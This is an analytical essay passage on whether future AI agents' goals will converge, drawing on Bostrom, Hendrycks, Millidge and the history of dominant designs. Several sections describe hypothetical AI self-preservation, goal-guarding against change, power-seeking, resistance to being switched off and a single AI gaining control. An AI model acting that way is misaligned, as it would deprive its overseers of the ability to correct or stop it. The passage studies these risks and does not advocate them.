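Very intelligent agents might also come to want the same things if, as some philosophers believe, there are moral facts and anyone who truly accepts one is moved to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that convergence is more likely if there are moral facts, but far from guaranteed. An agent could know the facts and not care, or avoid learning facts that would make it act against its interests. They see little reason to expect agreement if there are no moral facts. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which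 physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet.

Bostrom's other thesis, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things are useful for most goals. His examples include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable and gathering resources. An agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to make paperclips both have a use for money and computing power.

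Suppose an agent wants exactly one of ten outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one it wants. If it must choose between an option that keeps nine of them open and an option that leads only to the tenth, keeping the nine open is the better choice nine times out of ten. So agents with very different goals could behave alike for a long time, and an observer who saw them all collecting resources could not conclude that they wanted the same thing. An agent that protects its goals from change also resists adopting its rivals' goals. The instrumental convergence thesis therefore predicts that agents will use similar means and, if anything, that their goals will stay different.

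The argument for instrumental convergence also rests on assumptions. The nine-in-ten figure depends on goals being spread evenly over the outcomes, but a developer may have trained the agent to want the tenth outcome, such as finishing a small job and stopping. An agent with an hour's work to do gains nothing from acquiring a data centre. An agent among stronger rivals may do better by staying small and useful than by alarming them, so agents in different positions would choose different means. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about health also applies here. Agents gather resources in order to use them, and agents that looked alike while gathering would differ once they began using what they had. The likeness that instrumental convergence predicts may therefore be temporary, though it could last a very long time.

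### Whether competition removes variety

Competition could still make goals uniform by eliminating agents whose goals put them at a disadvantage. Hendrycks (2023) explains in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on anything, including species, ideas and software, if individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. He expects AI agents to meet all three conditions. He argues that even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier models because its developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments.

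How far one design spreads depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. Suppose a design starts with 1% of all agents and grows 10% faster per generation than the rest. Its ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99, rises by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and reaches 99 to 1 after about 96 generations. That would take 48 years at two generations a year, but just over three months if agents produced a successor every day.

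The calculation assumes that the design keeps its 10% advantage however common it becomes. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questions that assumption. He was responding to a worry he takes from the essayist Scott Alexander, that unrestrained competition would turn all agents into identical maximisers of their own reproduction. Plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform sunlit water, yet no single species has displaced the rest. Each organism has limited energy, so it cannot be good at everything, and each new species creates openings for others.

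Being common is also a disadvantage, because rivals adapt to whatever they meet most often. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. If the 10% advantage in the example shrank steadily as the design spread, and vanished once half the population had the design, it would spread no further. Attackers who concentrate on the most widespread agent could have this effect, as could customers who pay more for what is rare, as in Raghavan's model of competing users.

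But despite their variety, plankton use the same genetic code as almost every other known organism. That code became fixed in their ancestors billions of years ago, and selection has since produced whales and mushrooms without replacing it. An early design for AI agents could similarly persist even as agents come to vary greatly in their abilities and goals.

Hendrycks also expects many different agents, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, groups with varied members tend to make better decisions, and a varied population is more resilient, like a field sown with several kinds of seed. The resilience argument is weaker than the others, because a farmer chooses to sow several kinds, while an agent that outgrows its rivals benefits even if the population becomes less resilient. Hendrycks himself stresses that evolution does not work for the good of a species.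 Specialisation is a stronger reason to expect variety, since each specialist benefits from its own niche.

Hendrycks expects future agents to do many different jobs but share a disposition to spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Separate branches of life evolved eyes, teeth and camouflage, and he suggests that separate lines of AI could likewise become useful, or good at seeming useful, as well as hard to switch off and inclined to seek power. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so he expects the second to do better. The weak point in this argument is that the success of a behavior depends on the environment. If courts, customers and other agents reliably punish lawbreaking, the agent with more options loses its advantage, and Hendrycks proposes regulation and other institutions to bring this about.

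Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a bleaker future in which minds running on computers can buy in their abilities, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually the management of their own lives. Minds that keep doing these things for themselves are outcompeted by more efficient ones, until perhaps nothing conscious remains. In another of his scenarios, the minds stay conscious but work all the time, because play uses up resources. Either future could still contain a great variety of machinery, so an audit that counted designs would miss the loss of a whole class of activities that people value. Buying abilities from the same suppliers would also make minds more alike, for the same reasons that it makes companies' products alike now.

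Selection can also favour one trait without favouring any particular goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who care about the far future tend to save more. Suppose two groups have equal wealth that earns 5% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half of what it earns. After a century the first group owns about 92% of the total. But a patient investor can be an altruist, a miser or a fanatic, so this competition would make the wealthy alike in patience and might not make them alike in any other way. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the decisive choices may come too early for this process to matter.

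They also think differences could survive without a contest. Two groups with opposed ideals could divide the universe, one shaping the Milky Way and the other taking the remaining galaxies, and each could consider the result nearly perfect. That requires an agreement both sides can enforce, and a group able to take everything may not offer one.

### One winner or many

Variety would depend much less on selection if a single agent gained control before the others could respond. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that whether this happens depends on how fast an AI can improve itself compared with the length of its lead over rivals. If the leader is six months ahead and its ability doubles every four months, it is about 2.8 times as capable as its rivals. If its ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 67 million times as capable. Millidge notes that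 training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader in a close race would complete few rounds of improvement before the others caught up. Rivals that could not beat it alone could also combine against it.

He leans weakly towards a future with many AIs, and warns against confidence in any such forecast. His reasoning about training times is the part most likely to become outdated, since an agent that could improve without retraining from scratch would not have to wait months. In the keynote he also describes a slower route to a single agent. Human empires stopped growing partly because generals and officials served their own interests. An AI that sends out copies of itself would have much less of that problem, and smaller minds might find it worthwhile to join a large one until everything had merged. The resulting agent would draw its values from its members, because a mind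 would not join one that offered it nothing.

If one agent wins, the similarity between today's models matters mainly because it narrows the range of likely winners. If most candidates share a leaning, the winner will probably have it too, whatever the reason for the similarity.

### Copying rivals and copying oneself

Today's AI systems are alike because companies copy one another and use the same materials. They adopt a rival's network design, buy the same base model, train on the same web pages and collect answers from one another's models. Agents that copied themselves would make each lineage uniform without making different lineages more alike. If ten agents with ten different goals each made a thousand exact copies, there would be 10,000 copies but still ten goals. Variety would fall only if some lineages outgrew the others, exchanged parts or merged.

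AI systems may be able to share their weights or internal representations easily. Millidge compares this to bacteria passing genes to their neighbours and suggests that it could make populations more uniform. Agents could also merge and combine their goals. A commenter on the keynote describes how an agent devoted to staples, with 1% of the bargaining power, might merge with an agent devoted to paperclips. The merged agent would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, which both could prefer to fighting. Merging would therefore reduce the number of agents while preserving a small part of the minority's goal.

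Choosing a successor differs from copying because the chooser can get it wrong. A company picking a base model compares price and quality, and usually doesn't mind if the next product has different preferences from the last. Cognition, for example, deliberately trained away some of the behaviour of the model it built on. An agent that wanted its goals to survive would treat such a change as a failure. If agents choose their own successors and can check what they are passing on, their goals could therefore last much longer than preferences do across a company's products.

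Some present findings carry over to that setting better than others. The subliminal learning experiments do, because preferences passed most strongly between a teacher and a student with the same starting weights, and an agent and a modified copy that it trains on its own output are such a pair. The agent might pass on traits that neither it nor its owner knows about. The hiring models carry over too, because the trap that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe depends on each chooser ignoring how its choice affects others, whether or not the chooser is human. Genetic drift would affect any line of agents that reproduces by learning from limited samples, but not one that reproduces by exact copying.

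Agreement on metaphors among today's models is poor evidence that future agents will converge. A one-line instruction reduced it, and an agent with a reason to be original could give itself that instruction. Political leanings that a company chose for its customers are also little evidence about agents without customers. The shared metaphors and political leanings could still matter as starting points if agents copied themselves before anyone changed the defaults.

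### Industries that settle on one design

The argument that the similarity among today's AI systems is a passing phase draws on the history of other technologies. In 1978 the management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback described how a young industry tries many versions of a product until one becomes the dominant design, after which firms compete mainly by making it better and more cheaply. In 1990 Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman used long records of American cement, glass and minicomputer manufacturers to argue that this process repeats. After a technical breakthrough, rival designs compete, one usually wins, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. In their data, the winning design was never the one that introduced the breakthrough, and it lagged behind the best technology of its day.

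The car industry shows how long a cycle can last. American manufacturers built 4,192 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol. Ford introduced the petrol-driven Model T in 1908, electric starters soon replaced hand cranks, and by the 1930s steam and electric cars had almost vanished. Petrol and its close relative diesel then dominated for most of a century. Electric cars returned because of lithium batteries, which electronics companies had developed for portable devices. By 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were fully electric or plug-in hybrids.

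Cars in 1950 were very similar, and an observer could have given a partly correct explanation of why petrol was the best way to power them. But the best choice depended on the batteries available, just as the transformer's success may depend on chips that suit it.

Language models fit the pattern in some respects. Researchers tried several kinds of network before 2017, then settled on the transformer, and most improvements since have refined it. The advance that made large networks practical also came from outside the field, in chips made for video games. But Abernathy and Utterback expected a product to change less once a dominant design appeared, and the abilities of AI models are still changing quickly. Carmakers also had factories built around their engines, whereas an AI company can change its design with its next training run, although its chips and software are still better suited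 to the old one. The theory is also about designs, and gives no reason to expect that values, or the errors in shared text, will follow the same cycle.

History is also less reassuring than it seems, because scholars can identify a dominant design only in hindsight and tend to study industries in which something eventually changed. The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s and has survived the move to electric typewriters, computers and phones. Even a dominant design that is eventually replaced can last too long. If the transformer and its training data dominated for as long as the petrol engine did, they could still be in place when agents begin to choose their own successors, and whatever the agents then preserved might outlast the conditions that produced it.

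Systems can also remain alike while the features they share change. In Hendrycks's example of web browsers, Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated, but it fell behind as the web changed, and people left it for Google's Chrome. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Someone in 2002 could have correctly predicted that the browsers of the 2020s would be alike, but wrongly expected them to be like Internet Explorer.

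The same could be true of AI, where developers have replaced one set of popular parent models with another. How similar the systems are matters most for the risk that they all fail at once, so a succession of dominant designs is nearly as bad as a permanent one. Predicting which goals will prevail depends on which traits the systems share, and a model that dominates in 2026 but is abandoned by 2030 is weak evidence about that. The breaks between dominant designs matter for both concerns because they give new designs a chance. Anderson and Tushman found that most of the technical progress in the industries they studied happened while designs were competing.

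### How far the evidence shifts the odds

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if convergence will last ÷ probability of the evidence if likeness is a passing phase)

Suppose the similarity among today's AI systems is either lasting or temporary. Shared parts, data and suppliers would make the systems alike in either case, so the probability of seeing similarity like today's might be 0.95 if convergence is lasting and 0.9 if it is temporary. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.9 ≈ 1.06, which would move someone who began at 50% for lasting convergence to about 51%.

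Similarity between systems with separate data, designs and makers would be far more informative. The probability of finding it might be 0.6 if convergence will last, allowing for the chance that such systems are still too weak or too specialised to agree, and only 0.1 if convergence is a passing phase. The ratio of 6 would raise the same person's belief in lasting convergence from 50% to 86%, or someone else's from 20% to 60%. Failing to find the similarity would have a ratio of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, which would lower 50% to 31%.

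These probabilities are illustrative, but the gap between the two ratios doesn't depend on the exact values. More studies of the same kind would close the gap only slowly. Ten independent findings with a ratio of 1.06 would together raise a probability of 50% to only about 63%, and the actual studies are far from independent because many test the same companies' models on the same leaderboards.

The ratio of 6 is also easy to overstate because it assumes that the systems have nothing relevant in common. If a hidden common source raises the probability of likeness in a passing phase from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio falls to 2 and the person at 50% moves only to 67%. Most of the real candidates have such a source.

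### Systems that come close to separate origins

Chess is one of the clearest test cases for convergence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second using rules written by its programmers. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself, so it had no human games to imitate. Yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many concepts used by human players could be read from the network's internal signals. This is evidence of a shared solution, since keeping track of things like which side has the stronger pieces helps any player win. But a concept can be readable from the network without being central to how it plays. Chess therefore supports convergence of abilities where success is well defined, but it provides no evidence about whether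 goals converge, because the rules give every player the same goal.

Other candidates come less close. Text and image networks are trained on separate data, but people produced both kinds. The seven materials models may share a source of training data. Falcon3's Mamba version and Llama differ in design and maker but may have learned from much of the same web text. Each of these comparisons probably warrants a ratio above 1.06, but none warrants 6.

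No pair of separately built AI systems gives good evidence about whether goals converge, so Millidge turns to animals. In the keynote, he argues that affection, play, curiosity and even envy are clearly useful in competition because they help animals explore, cooperate and punish cheats. Competing AIs might therefore evolve something similar. He lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and good memories of who cheated, and says AIs may not meet them. Agents that could calculate each time whether cheating would benefit them would not need a general rule against it.

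His example of pets has the usual weakness of such evidence, which is that the likeness is partly inherited. Dogs and people are both mammals and got much of their emotional equipment from common ancestors. Cooperation in social insects, whose line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, is better evidence that competition repeatedly rewards cooperating, but it is much less clear whether those insects feel anything like affection. One commenter on the talk argued that, even without AI, evolution could have produced other tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another distinguished agents that value friendship for its own sake from agents that cooperate only while it benefits them. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but does not always do so, and that stable cooperation among AIs need not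 include people.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether models are alike because of shared origins or shared solutions by training pairs that share some origins and not others. Text, network design and post-training data can each be shared or separate, which gives eight kinds of pair. Similarity from shared origins should shrink as the models share less, while similarity from shared solutions should rise with skill even in pairs that share nothing. Using small research models would make the experiment affordable, although the results may not hold for large ones. Text is the hardest to separate, because two collections of web pages with no documents in common still contain many of the same facts, jokes and mistakes. Comparing a language model with a network trained on radar or chemical measurements would reduce this overlap, but only for the narrow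 range of subjects that both models' data cover.

Companies also run an informal version of this test whenever they change base-model suppliers. If Cursor or Cognition moved to a base model unrelated to Kimi, outsiders could check which errors and preferences the new product shared with the old. Any that disappeared would have come from the old base model, while the rest would have come from the company's own training, data used to train both base models, or the task. The test is therefore better at identifying traits inherited from a base model than at proving a shared solution.

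Testing whether goals converge calls for a different experiment. Researchers could simulate a market in which agents earn resources and use them to train or select successors, then run it many times from different starting goals. If every run ended with the same goal, competition would be favouring that goal, and the makeup of the first agents would matter little. If each run instead settled on a single goal but the goal differed between runs, luck or an early lead would have decided the outcome. Today's models would then matter as possible ancestors of future agents, rather than as evidence of where all agents are heading. The market's rules would determine much of the result, so researchers would also need to vary the penalties for theft, how freely agents could copy themselves and whether rare products earned more than common ones.
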